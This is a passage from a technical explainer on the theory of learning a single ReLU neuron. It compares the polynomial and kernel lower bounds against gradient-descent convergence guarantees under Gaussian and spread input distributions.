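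The range of biases is also wider than it needs to be. At unit norm it extends to about 6d, but a neuron whose hyperplane lies hundreds of standard deviations from the origin is zero or linear on practically every input. The constant function and the d coordinates of x are enough to fit all such neurons. At d = 100 and a squared error of 4·10⁻¹⁶, these 101 features fit every neuron whose hyperplane is more than about 8 standard deviations from the origin, so the hard neuron must be closer.

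For neurons of moderate norm at moderate accuracy, the sawtooth argument gives no bound. An expansion in polynomials shows what happens there.

### The neuron as a sum of polynomials

Take a neuron with ‖v‖ = 1 and b = 0, so that z = v·x is a standard Gaussian variable and the label is max(0, z). The Hermite polynomials

He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

are orthogonal to one another under the Gaussian distribution, and He_k has mean square k!. The Hermite expansion of a function g is

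g(z) = μ_0 + μ_1·He_1(z) + (μ_2/2!)·He_2(z) + (μ_3/3!)·He_3(z) + …, with μ_k = E[g(z)·He_k(z)].

Degree k contributes μ_k²/k! to the mean square E[g(z)²], and there are no cross terms.

For the ReLU, μ_0 = 1/√(2π) and μ_1 = 1/2. From degree 2 on, integrating by parts twice leaves the second derivative of the ReLU, which is a unit spike at zero, so that

μ_k = He_{k−2}(0)/√(2π).

Odd Hermite polynomials vanish at zero, so the ReLU has no component of any odd degree above 1. Degrees 0 to 4 contribute 1/(2π), 1/4, 1/(4π), 0 and 1/(48π), and degree 6 contributes 1/(160π). The contributions from all degrees sum to 1/2.

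Cutting the expansion off at degree ℓ gives the best approximation among all polynomials of degree ℓ or less in the d coordinates of x, not just those in z. A learner that does not know v has to work with all d coordinates, and there are (d + ℓ)!/(d!·ℓ!) polynomial terms of degree ℓ or less in d variables.

| Highest degree | Squared error left | Share of the neuron's mean square | Polynomial terms for d = 100 |
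|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3408 | 68% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0908 | 18% | 101 |
| 2 | 0.0113 | 2.3% | 5,151 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.93% | 4,598,126 |
| 6 | 0.0026 | 0.53% | 1,705,904,746 |

The neuron itself has 100 unknown weights.

The best quadratic approximation to the ReLU, about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², is already quite accurate. It gives almost exactly 2 at z = 2 and 0 at z = −2. The fit is worse near the kink, where it gives 0.2 instead of 0, and far out, where it gives 3.5 instead of 3 at z = 3. Higher degrees improve the fit only slowly because polynomials are smooth and the ReLU has a kink.

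Adding a bias that makes the neuron rarely active greatly increases the share of its mean square that low-degree polynomials miss. With the kink at z = 1, the neuron is active on 16% of the inputs, and the best quadratic leaves 19% of its mean square unexplained. With the kink at z = 2, the neuron is active on 2.3% of the inputs, and the best quadratic leaves 65% unexplained. The absolute errors are small (0.014 and 0.0037) because a rarely active neuron has a small mean square.

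### How many features or examples buy one more degree

All this would matter little if kernels could do better than polynomials of low degree. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that a large family of them cannot. Their inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, which is close to the Gaussian setting because a standard Gaussian vector in high dimension has a length near √d. For a target f, write f_{>ℓ} for the part of f orthogonal to every polynomial of degree ℓ or less. Fix ℓ and a small positive δ, and let d grow. Then, with probability tending to 1:

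- Random features max(0, w_i·x − u), or the same with another activation function in place of this shifted ReLU: if the number of neurons N lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), the best fit has squared error ‖f_{>ℓ}‖², up to a vanishing fraction of ‖f‖².
- NTK features of a two-layer network: for N in the same range, the best fit has squared error ‖f_{>ℓ+1}‖², again up to a vanishing fraction of ‖f‖².
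- Kernels that depend only on the inner product x·x': if the number of examples n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), no kernel predictor has an error noticeably below ‖f_{>ℓ}‖², whatever its coefficients. Once n is also well above d^ℓ·log d, kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared norm of θ) reaches this error.

The NTK gains a degree in the second statement only because each neuron supplies d features instead of one. With p features, both methods reach a degree of roughly log p/log d, while kernels with n examples reach log n/log d.

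The third statement covers the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual Gaussian initialization, because that kernel is also rotation-invariant. The lower bound holds for any training loss and any penalty strength. Shrinking the penalty to zero, so that the predictor passes through all the training points, doesn't hurt, but it doesn't raise the degree either.

The lower bounds hold for the plain ReLU, but the matching upper bounds assume that the activation function has a non-zero Hermite coefficient at every degree up to the one in question. The plain ReLU's coefficients are zero at odd degrees from 3 on, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues use a shifted ReLU with u = 0.5 in their simulations. These zero coefficients should not matter when the target is itself a ReLU neuron without a bias, because the target's coefficients are zero at the same degrees.

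For such a neuron of unit norm, the error of a rotation-invariant kernel falls in steps as the sample size grows. It is about 0.09 between d and d² examples, 0.0113 between d² and d⁴, and 0.0046 between d⁴ and d⁶. The second step extends to d⁴ because the neuron has no degree-3 component for the kernel to learn. With d = 100, this step runs from ten thousand to a hundred million examples, a range that Ghorbani and colleagues consider typical of modern machine learning. More data hardly helps the kernel within this range, though the edges of the steps are less sharp at finite d than in the limit of large d.

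Their simulations show the effect with polynomial targets. In 20 to 100 dimensions, they fitted random features by least squares to a quadratic target, the sum of x_i² over half the coordinates minus the same sum over the other half. The fits did no better than predicting a constant. NTK features learned this target but failed in 30 and 50 dimensions on a cubic one, the sum of (x_i³ − 3x_i) over all coordinates.

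These theorems and those of Yehudai and Shamir do not imply each other. Ghorbani and colleagues show that every direction of v is hard at unit norm and constant accuracy. But their theorems cover only rotation-invariant kernels and two kinds of features, and their bounds are only polynomial in d.

### From a fixed degree to an exponential bound

For a fixed accuracy, then, a kernel can learn the unit-norm neuron from a number of examples polynomial in d. The power of d depends on the accuracy. For large ℓ, Stirling's formula applied to the Hermite coefficients gives

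squared error left after degree ℓ ≈ 0.042·ℓ^(−3/2).

Reaching a squared error of ε therefore takes a polynomial of degree about (0.042/ε)^(2/3), and the number of features or examples needed is about d raised to that degree. Each tenfold reduction in the error multiplies the degree by 4.6. For ε = 0.001, the exact coefficients give degree 12, and in 100 variables there are more than 4·10¹⁵ polynomial terms up to that degree.

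The theorems above keep ℓ fixed as d grows, so they do not apply when the accuracy improves with d. The counting argument from the previous section does, if we apply it to one degree at a time. Split the neuron on the sphere into parts g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + …, where g_k is a polynomial of degree k orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. On the sphere, polynomials of this kind form a space of some number N_k of dimensions, and for fixed k this number is of order d^k. They are the spherical harmonics of degree k. Turning v through all directions turns g_k through this space without favoring any part of it. On average over v, p features therefore capture at most a fraction p/N_k of the squared norm of g_k. Cross terms between different degrees average to zero, and N_k increases with k, so for any p features fixed in advance

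average squared error ≥ (1 − p/N_k)·(‖g_k‖² + ‖g_{k+1}‖² + …).

The bound requires no symmetry in the features and holds for any d ≥ 3. For d = 100 and k = 4, N_4 is 4,416,225 and the sum on the right is 0.0109, slightly below its Gaussian value. With any choice of 2.2 million features, the average squared error is therefore at least 0.005. The bound also holds for Gaussian inputs, because the length of x factors out of a neuron without a bias.

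When ℓ is comparable to d, the error left on the sphere becomes about 0.042·(ℓ + ℓ²/d)^(−3/2). At ℓ = d this is 0.015·d^(−3/2), while the number of spherical harmonics of degree d grows like 4^d, up to a power of d. Kernels therefore need exponentially many fixed features to reach a squared error of order d^(−3/2), which is much larger than the d⁻⁶ in the sawtooth proof. In 100 dimensions, reducing the average squared error to about 7·10⁻⁶ takes more than 6·10⁵⁸ fixed features. If the neuron is scaled up so that the squared error is constant, a neuron without a bias needs exponentially many features once its norm is of order d^(3/4), instead of the d³ that the sawtooth proof gives.

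A learner that can search for the direction v can find it using a single degree, whereas a kernel method needs enough examples for every degree it fits. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that depend on x only through one unknown direction, such as a ReLU neuron. Its lower bound on the number of examples needed to find that direction is the smallest of the bounds for the separate degrees, because the learner can use whichever degree needs the fewest examples. A ReLU neuron has a large component of degree 1, from which a simple spectral algorithm can find v with a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are somewhat noisy. The learner then only has to fit a function of one variable.

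### A kernel that learns every bounded neuron

A theorem that seems to point the other way came out before any of these lower bounds. Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, gave a kernel-based algorithm that learns any neuron max(0, w·x) with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 when the inputs have length at most 1. It runs in time

2^(O(1/ε))·d^(O(1)),

where ε is the allowed excess loss. The dependence on d is polynomial for every fixed ε, and even for ε as small as a constant times 1/log d. The inputs can follow any distribution on the unit ball. The labels can be arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, in which case the algorithm competes with the best neuron.

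The method starts from a polynomial q(t) = β_0 + β_1·t + … + β_D·t^D that stays within ε of max(0, t) for all t between −1 and 1. A degree D of order 1/ε is enough, with coefficients whose squares add up to at most 2^(O(1/ε)). To see why d drops out of the number of examples, take the kernel

k(x, x') = 1 + x·x' + (x·x')² + … + (x·x')^D.

Its features are products of up to D coordinates of x. In these features, q(w·x) is a linear predictor θ·φ(x) with

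‖θ‖² = β_0² + β_1²·‖w‖² + … + β_D²·‖w‖^(2D).

For ‖w‖ ≤ 1 this is at most the sum of the squared β_j, in any dimension. The squared length of φ(x) is k(x, x), which is at most D + 1 for inputs in the unit ball. In standard guarantees for linear predictors of bounded norm, the number of examples required grows with ‖θ‖²·k(x, x)/ε², not with the number of features.

Gaussian inputs have squared length about d, so for the same kernel, k(x, x) is about d^D, where D is the degree. The guarantee then requires at least on the order of d^D examples, so this number depends on the dimension again. This agrees with the barrier that Ghorbani and colleagues found.

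One can also scale the inputs to length 1 first. The kernel is then well-behaved, but the labels of a unit-norm neuron shrink to a typical size of 1/√d, and their mean square becomes 1/(2d), which is 0.005 in 100 dimensions. Always predicting zero meets the guarantee for any ε above this, so the guarantee is only informative when ε is below 1/(2d), and the running time 2^(O(1/ε)) is then exponential in d. The hard neuron of Yehudai and Shamir has norm d³, so scaling both its weights and the inputs to length 1 turns a squared error of 1/50 into 1/(50d⁷). Even ignoring the neuron's bias, the result of Goel and colleagues does not guarantee that accuracy in polynomial time.

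So the two results agree, and which one applies depends on how large ‖w‖·‖x‖ is compared with the accuracy. Goel and colleagues also give evidence that some limit of this kind is unavoidable when labels are arbitrary. They consider inputs of n bits, each 0 or 1, whose length can reach √n. An algorithm that learned neurons on these inputs, in their sense, in time g(ε)·poly(n) for any function g would also learn parities of a few bits from noisy labels, which is a notoriously hard problem. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) describes the obstacle as arising when |w·x| tends to infinity with n. Unlike the lower bounds for kernels, this hardness result applies to every algorithm, but it does not rule out efficient learning when a neuron generates the labels.

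### When the inputs vary mostly along the relevant directions

The result of Goel and colleagues is most useful for inputs that have a large component along w. Standard Gaussian inputs do not, because they vary equally in every direction and only one direction affects the label. Real data often vary more in some directions than in others. In photographs, for example, most of the variation between images is in the low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), which also carry most of the information about what an image shows.

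Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, built a model of this situation. The target depends only on the part of x in a subspace of d_0 dimensions. Inside this subspace each coordinate has variance r², and outside it variance 1. Both d_0 and r² are powers of d. A neuron whose weight vector lies in the subspace is one possible target. Kernel ridge regression with a smooth rotation-invariant kernel then follows the same staircase as before, but with d replaced by the effective dimension

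d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²).

A kernel method fits the components of the target up to degree ℓ once the sample size n is well above d_eff^ℓ·log d_eff, where d_eff is the effective dimension. It fits no higher-degree components while n stays below d_eff^(ℓ+1−δ).

The simulations use d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16. With r² = 1, the effective dimension is 1,024, and d_eff², the scale for quadratic components, is about a million. With r² = 8, the effective dimension falls to 128 and the scale to 16,384. From r² = 64 on, they are 16 and 256, and the kernel does as well as one that uses only the coordinates in the 16-dimensional subspace. It still needs more samples for each higher degree within that subspace, so the barrier is lower but remains.

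In this model, the best error that a two-layer network of given width can achieve does not depend on r². The advantage of networks over the NTK therefore shrinks as r² grows and, as far as these bounds can show, disappears at r² = d/d_0. This result is about approximation, not training. In the simulations, the trained network also got worse as the inputs became more even, though less quickly than the kernel, and Ghorbani and colleagues had no explanation for this.

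They also tested the idea on images. On Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes), a two-layer network, its NTK and random features all had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images, which makes the inputs vary more evenly across directions, the network lost some accuracy and the kernel methods lost much more. The kernels also fell behind when they replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same covariance, so that the label depended on directions with little variation. This happened on Fashion-MNIST and, for a convolutional network and its NTK, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These are classification tasks, and a flat subspace is a crude description of images, so the experiments support the direction of the effect but not the formula for d_eff.

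In most datasets, the variance also falls gradually from one principal direction to the next, instead of dropping once from r² to 1. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, analyzed Gaussian inputs whose variances decay as a power law. They worked out how the kernel inherits this decay and showed, for one kernel, that the number of examples needed again depends on an effective dimension instead of d.

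In August 2026, *Learning between the peaks* extended this to exact formulas for the error of kernel ridge regression with polynomial kernels. If the variances decay fast enough, the effective dimension stays finite however large d becomes. The staircase can also disappear. Depending on how the target's components decay, the kernel either learns a given degree abruptly, as with even inputs, or improves smoothly as a power of the number of examples. For targets that depend on one direction, such as a ReLU neuron, the learning curve depends strongly on how well that direction aligns with the principal directions of the data. Two neurons with the same norm and bias can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the same kernel, which cannot happen when the inputs are standard Gaussian and the kernel is rotation-invariant.

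## How does gradient descent find a neuron without a bias?

A kernel has to fit each degree of the target with features that do not depend on v. Gradient descent on a single neuron max(0, w·x) adjusts only the vector w, and it succeeds if w converges to v. With standard Gaussian inputs, the loss has a closed form, so we can follow the descent exactly.

### A loss with two lengths and one angle

Papers on this problem usually put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error. The loss is then

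F(w) = ½·E[(max(0, w·x) − max(0, v·x))²],

and the squared error is 2F(w). Expanding the square gives three averages. As before, E[max(0, w·x)²] = ‖w‖²/2, and likewise for v. The cross term depends only on the part of x in the plane through w and v. There, a Gaussian input has a uniformly random direction and a mean squared length of 2, and both neurons are active when it falls in a wedge of angle π − θ, where θ is the angle between w and v. Integrating over the wedge gives

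E[max(0, w·x)·max(0, v·x)] = (1/2π)·‖w‖·‖v‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ),

a formula that Cho and Saul published in 2009. The loss is therefore

F(w) = ¼‖w‖² + ¼‖v‖² − (1/2π)·‖w‖·‖v‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ).

Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, worked out the derivative of the cross term, and Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, wrote out the loss and gradient for sums of several neurons. For a single neuron the gradient is

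∇F(w) = w/2 − (1/2π)·(‖v‖·sin θ·w/‖w‖ + (π − θ)·v).

Neither formula contains the dimension d. The gradient always lies in the plane through w and v, so gradient descent stays in that plane. Independent zero-mean noise on the labels adds a constant to F but does not change the gradient.

The loss is not convex. If v has length 1, two opposite weight vectors of length 1/π perpendicular to v both have a loss of 0.225. The origin, halfway between them, has a loss of 0.25, and a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

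Even so, the gradient formula shows why descent works. With step size η, one step gives

new w = (1 − η/2 + η·‖v‖·sin θ/(2π‖w‖))·w + (η·(π − θ)/(2π))·v.

For η below 2, the step multiplies w by a positive factor and adds a positive multiple of v, so it turns w towards v unless θ is exactly 0 or 180 degrees. The amount of v it adds is proportional to (π − θ)/(2π), the share of inputs on which both neurons are active. At 180 degrees this share is zero, so the step only shrinks w towards the origin.

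### Six steps from a right angle

Start with a unit vector w at right angles to a unit vector v. This is close to what a random start looks like in high dimension. Write each vector as a pair of coordinates, the first along v and the second along the initial w. At w = (0, 1) the gradient is

½·(0, 1) − (1/2π)·((0, 1) + (π/2)·(1, 0)) = (−0.25, 0.341).

Subtracting the gradient with step size 1 gives w = (0.25, 0.659). The angle to v falls from 90 to about 69 degrees, and the loss falls from 0.341 to 0.192. Repeating the calculation gives the following path.

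| Step | Coordinates of w | Angle to v | Loss F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 90° | 0.341 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.66) | 69° | 0.192 |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.47) | 44° | 0.106 |
| 3 | (0.70, 0.31) | 24° | 0.044 |
| 4 | (0.84, 0.18) | 12° | 0.014 |
| 5 | (0.92, 0.10) | 6° | 0.0039 |
| 6 | (0.96, 0.05) | 3° | 0.0010 |

Close to v, the gradient is about (w − v)/2, so a gradient step with step size 1 halves the distance to v and cuts the loss to a quarter. After six steps the squared error is about 0.002, already lower than that of the best degree-6 polynomial.

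The length of v hardly matters either. Multiplying both v and w by the same number multiplies the gradient by that number, so the whole path scales with them. For example, when d = 100, a target v of norm d³ has length one million. If gradient descent starts from a much shorter w at right angles to v, steps of size 1 bring the squared error below 1/50 within 25 steps, because each step roughly halves the distance to v.

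These steps use the exact gradient of the population loss. A real learner has to estimate this gradient from examples. It may also start at an angle much larger than 90 degrees, and its inputs may not be Gaussian.

### Starting at zero or very near it

Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived the same gradient and used it to study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If w starts closer to v than the origin is (‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖), its distance to v shrinks to zero. These starting points form a ball around v whose surface passes through the origin.

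A learner that does not know v cannot aim for this ball. If it draws w uniformly from a ball around the origin with a radius of γ‖v‖ for some γ > 1, it lands in Tian's region with probability at most γ^(−d). Very close to the origin, however, the surface of the region looks like a flat plane, and nearly half of all small vectors lie on the right side of it. Tian proved that the flow converges to v with probability at least (1 − ε)/2 if w starts at a uniformly random point within

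r ≤ ε·√(2π/(d + 1))·‖v‖

of the origin. In 100 dimensions, a radius of 0.025·‖v‖ gives a probability of at least 0.45. This is a limit of the proof and not of the method: the worked example starts at a distance of √2 from v, well outside the region, and converges all the same.

Soltanolkotabi (2017), in *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent*, started at exactly w = 0. ReLU has no derivative there, so one has to choose a value for it, and any positive choice makes the first step a multiple of the average of y·x over the examples. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2,

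2·E[max(0, v·x)·x] = E[(v·x)·x] + E[|v·x|·x] = v + 0.

The second average is zero because x and −x are equally likely and their terms cancel. With the right step size and enough data, a single step from zero therefore lands very near v.

The theorem covers n Gaussian examples without noise, where n must exceed a constant times d (fewer are enough if the learner knows, for example, that v has few non-zero entries). With probability at least 1 − 9e^(−γn), for a fixed constant γ, the distance to v after τ steps is at most (1/2)^τ·‖v‖. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about log(1/ε) steps, each requiring computation proportional to n·d. The gradient formula printed in the paper is twice as large as it should be on active inputs. With the paper's step size of 1, it would move a w near v to about 2v − w, on the other side of v. Halving the step size after the first step corrects this.

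Mousavi Kalan, Soltanolkotabi and Avestimehr (2019), in *Fitting ReLUs via SGD and Quantized SGD*, extended the result to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random batches of m examples. Their theorem needs a start within about 2.5% of v, relative to its length, or closer if the failure probability is to be small. One full gradient step from zero provides such a start when n is of order d. From there, the expected squared distance to v shrinks at each step by the factor

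1 − 9/(16·(9d/m + 25/16)).

With batches much larger than the input dimension d, each step multiplies the error by about 0.64. With single examples the factor is about 1 − 1/(16d), so the number of steps grows in proportion to d. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples started from a random point instead, and the error still fell geometrically.

Starting at zero is a special case, though, because the gradient is discontinuous there. At a tiny w at right angles to v, the formula gives a step in the direction of w/‖w‖ + (π/2)·v/‖v‖, which reduces the angle to v from 90 degrees to about 32. The argument also requires E[max(0, v·x)·x] to point along v, which holds for spherically symmetric inputs but not in general.

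### Inputs that spread out in every plane

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, looked for conditions that are easy to check and that allow an ordinary random start. Their target has ‖v‖ = 1, and σ stands for the activation function, which may be ReLU or something else. They make two assumptions, with positive constants α, β and γ:

- Project the inputs onto the plane through v and any other vector w. The projected inputs have a density of at least β everywhere within distance α of the origin.
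- The function σ never decreases, and its slope is at least γ between 0 and 2α.

For ReLU, γ is 1. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the first assumption with the same α and β in every dimension, because their projection onto a plane is always a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. The input distribution does not have to be symmetric.

Theorem 4.2 then states that if ‖w‖ ≤ 2 and the angle between w and v is at most π − δ,

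∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴βγ²/(8√2))·sin³(δ/4)·‖w − v‖².

A positive left-hand side means that a small step against the gradient brings w closer to v. The proof writes it as an average over inputs:

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))·σ'(w·x)·(w·x − v·x)].

Since σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, and the slope between them is never negative. Every input therefore contributes at least zero, so leaving some out cannot raise the average. Yehudai and Shamir keep the inputs on which both neurons are active and whose projection lies within α of the origin. For ReLU, the product on these inputs is ((w − v)·x)². Their projections fill a slice of a disc with an angle of at least δ, where the density is at least β, and integrating over the slice gives the bound.

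The bound becomes useless only as w approaches the direction opposite to v, where the slice shrinks to nothing. For ReLU, the only possible stationary point other than v is the origin.

If w starts with ‖w − v‖ < 1, it is away from the origin and less than 90 degrees from v. Theorem 4.2 then applies with δ = π/2, the distance shrinks, and w stays in the region. With λ = α⁴βγ²/210, Theorem 5.3 gives the following rates:

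- Under gradient flow, ‖w(t) − v‖² ≤ ‖w(0) − v‖²·exp(−λt).
- For gradient descent, suppose that ‖x‖² ≤ c_1 and that the slope of σ is at most c_2. With a step size η of at most λ/(2c_1²c_2⁴), and with λ capped at 1, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − ηλ/2.
- For SGD with one fresh example per step, suppose that the start satisfies ‖w − v‖² ≤ 1 − ε_1. A step size proportional to ε_1²ε_2²/log(2/δ) brings the squared distance down to ε_2 after 2·log(1/ε_2)/(λη) steps. The failure probability is δ times a number of order log(1/ε_2), where δ is now a parameter that the user chooses.

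The proof for SGD needs more care because an update on a single example can push w out of the safe region. The proof divides training into blocks of about 1/η steps and uses a concentration inequality to show that, with high probability, w stays in the region throughout each block and its distance to v shrinks by a constant factor by the end.

To start in the region, Yehudai and Shamir draw each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and a small standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2). Their Lemma 5.1 says this works with probability more than ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). The proof bounds the Gaussian error function from the wrong side, so the coefficient of τd should be about 0.8 instead of ¼. With either coefficient, the bound is close to one half when τ is much smaller than 1/d. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) later raised the bound to 1 − e^(−Ω(d))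 with a different proof.

The guaranteed rates are very pessimistic. For Gaussian inputs, the best choice is α = 2, and at the first point of the worked example the theorem guarantees a ratio of ∇F(w)·(w − v) to ‖w − v‖² of at least 0.0017, while the exact ratio is 0.295. For gradient descent in 100 dimensions (where a bound on the fourth moment of ‖x‖ can replace the bound c_1), the theorem gives a bound of about 10¹⁰ steps to reduce the squared distance by a factor of e, while the exact calculation gives one or two. These theorems prove that the number of steps is polynomial, but their bounds are poor estimates of the actual number.

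### When the angle can only shrink

For a ReLU neuron and spherically symmetric inputs, Yehudai and Shamir raise the guaranteed probability of success from about one half to nearly 1. Rotating such inputs does not change their distribution, as with the standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a ball. The proof tracks the angle between w and v instead of assuming that the distance between them starts small.

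Under gradient flow, this angle never increases (Lemma 6.2). With Gaussian inputs, this follows from the gradient formula, as above. For other symmetric inputs, the proof pairs each input with its mirror image on the other side of the line through w. The two are equally likely, and whenever one pulls w away from v, the other pulls it back at least as strongly.

Lemma 6.3 rules out the remaining risk, that w shrinks to the origin, where the angle θ is undefined. It shows that the length of w cannot decrease once it is small compared with a threshold that depends on θ. For θ up to 90 degrees, the threshold is at least ½.

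Together with Theorem 4.2, the two lemmas give Theorem 6.4. If w(0) is not zero, has length at most 2 and makes an angle of at most π − ε with v, then for all t

‖w(t) − v‖² ≤ ‖w(0) − v‖²·exp(−λt), with λ = (α⁴β/(8√2))·sin³(ε/8).

The printed theorem omits the square on the right-hand side, but the proof includes it. A common initialization draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. With probability 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), the initial weight vector then has length at most 2 and makes an angle of at most 135 degrees with v. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, training fails only if the weight vector starts at the origin or points exactly opposite to v, which happens with probability zero for a random start. Yehudai and Shamir prove the theorem for gradient flow and expect it to carry over to gradient descent and SGD.

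The angle does not always shrink when the inputs lack this symmetry. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions with v = (1, 0) and Gaussian inputs of unit variance centred on (0, 1) instead of the origin. From each of the starting points (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), w eventually reached v, but from the first two the angle grew at first. The third is already at 180 degrees, the largest possible angle. At (−1, 1), the direction of descent works out to about (0.92, −1.66). Most inputs have a second coordinate near 1, so the second weight makes the predictions too large, and reducing it is the fastest way to lower the loss. Because it shrinks faster than the first weight, w turns towards −v. During the runs the angle seemed to take every value up to 180 degrees, so a proof that relies on w staying within a safe range of angles could not cover this case.

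Two or more neurons are harder to learn. Safran and Shamir studied targets that are sums of k neurons with orthogonal weight vectors, and trained networks of the same form on the exact Gaussian loss. With 6 neurons, 0.3% of random starts ended in a local minimum that was not the solution, and with 20 neurons 94% did. A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these minima exist. In their experiments, which went up to 20 neurons, networks with at least two more neurons than the target never got stuck. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on a network of two ReLU neurons, with both layers trainable, learns a linear target from a finite sample.

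### Inputs and activations that defeat gradient descent

Some condition on the inputs is necessary. Theorem 3.1 of Yehudai and Shamir concerns ReLU and any initialization that draws the weights independently of one another. For each such initialization there are inputs of length at most 1 and a target with ‖v‖ = 1 on which gradient descent fails. With probability at least 1 − exp(−d/4), the loss stays at least 1/(8d) above its minimum forever. (The inequality used in the proof gives only 1 − exp(−d/8), which makes no real difference.)

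The construction uses d equally likely inputs, one along each coordinate axis. The i-th input is either +1 or −1 times the i-th unit vector, whichever sign makes the neuron less likely to be active on it at the start. The target is active on every input and gives each the label 1/√d. Only the i-th weight affects the prediction on the i-th input. If the neuron starts inactive on that input, the gradient for that weight is zero, so the weight does not change and the neuron stays inactive there. On average this happens for at least half of the inputs, and with overwhelming probability for at least a quarter. Each such input adds 1/(2d²) to the loss, so d/4 of them add 1/(8d).

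Always predicting zero has a loss of 1/(2d) on this problem, so the theorem guarantees a loss of at least a quarter of that. A linear model fits the data perfectly because v·x equals 1/√d on every input, so a kernel method with d features succeeds where gradient descent on the right neuron fails. The spread assumption excludes this example because almost every part of the space is empty. Brutzkus and Globerson found a similar dependence on the inputs for a convolutional network that applies one ReLU neuron to separate blocks of the input and averages the results. Learning this network is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs when there are two or more blocks, but gradient descent learns it in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian.

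A condition on the activation is also necessary, even for Gaussian inputs. Shamir's result on periodic functions shows that if σ is periodic, an exponentially small amount of noise is enough to make the path of any gradient method independent of v for exponentially many steps. The same is true if σ is periodic only over a range of order d around zero, because inputs outside this range are exponentially rare. Requiring σ never to decrease excludes these cases. If the slope is also bounded away from zero everywhere, as in a "leaky" ReLU that keeps a small slope on the negative side, every input can contribute to the gradient, and gradient descent converges from any starting point under very mild conditions on the inputs.

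### Learning without the gate

Two older algorithms avoid the dead inputs altogether. GLMtron (Kakade and colleagues, 2011) starts at w = 0 and repeats

new w = w + E[(y − max(0, w·x))·x],

where the average runs over the training examples. This is the gradient step with the factor 1(w·x ≥ 0) left out, so an example with a positive label pulls on w even when the neuron is inactive on it. Isotron (Kalai and Sastry, 2009) does not even need to know the activation function. It alternates steps of this kind with fitting the best non-decreasing function of w·x to the labels.

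The proof for GLMtron is short and needs no spread or symmetry. Let the inputs have length at most 1, and let e be the error max(0, w·x) − max(0, v·x). After one step the squared distance to v is

‖w − v‖² − 2·E[e·(w − v)·x] + ‖E[e·x]‖².

ReLU never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, so e·(w − v)·x is at least e². The last term is at most E[e²] because the inputs have length at most 1. Each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least the current squared error, E[e²]. The squared distance starts at ‖v‖² and cannot become negative, so the squared error must reach ε or below within ‖v‖²/ε steps. For inputs of length up to R, a step size of 1/R² gives a bound of R²‖v‖²/ε steps, which is still polynomial.

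Vardi and colleagues note that both algorithms can also learn a neuron with a bias. A single neuron is therefore not inherently hard to learn, and research on gradient descent examines whether the standard method can learn it too. When it does, it can be much faster. Soltanolkotabi points out that Isotron is guaranteed to reach an error of ε in on the order of 1/ε steps, compared with log(1/ε) for gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. The proof above assumes that the labels come from a neuron, and learning from arbitrary labels is much harder.

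### One feature that moves

In the worked example, the learner starts with a single feature, max(0, w·x), with w at right angles to v. If w stays fixed, this feature is nearly useless, because even the best coefficient, 1/π, leaves a squared error of 0.449, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. Gradient descent instead keeps the coefficient at 1 and moves w, which reduces the squared error to 0.002 after six steps.

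The kernel lower bounds do not apply to this feature because it depends on v. The learned neuron has only one feature at a time, but the labels determine which one. Its d weights can produce any neuron max(0, w·x), and no finite-dimensional space contains all of these functions.

Gradient descent needs little nonlinearity to find the neuron. Its first step from zero follows the average of y·x, which is linear in the labels, so a linear method could also compute it. With Gaussian inputs, linear regression recovers v/2, which gives the exact direction of v, but it then predicts v·x/2 plus a constant, with a squared error of 0.09 for a unit v. The neuron uses the same vector inside the maximum. A kernel method cannot do this because the feature it would need depends on the labels, and its features are fixed before training.

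Vardi and colleagues note that the lower bounds of Yehudai and Shamir and of Kamath and colleagues require a target with a bias. The spherical harmonics argument works without one, so the gap between kernels and gradient descent also exists for neurons without a bias once their norm is of order d^(3/4). For gradient descent on Gaussian inputs, each doubling of the norm adds only about one step.

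## Does gradient descent also learn neurons with a bias?

The lower bounds built on the sawtooth need neurons with a bias, but the guarantees for gradient descent described so far cover only neurons without one. In 2019, Yehudai and Shamir wrote in a footnote that the missing bias was "not a real impediment for the analysis". Two years later, they worked out that analysis with Gal Vardi and found that gradient descent can fail in new ways when there is a bias. It still finds the target if it starts in the right place and the target's bias is not too negative.

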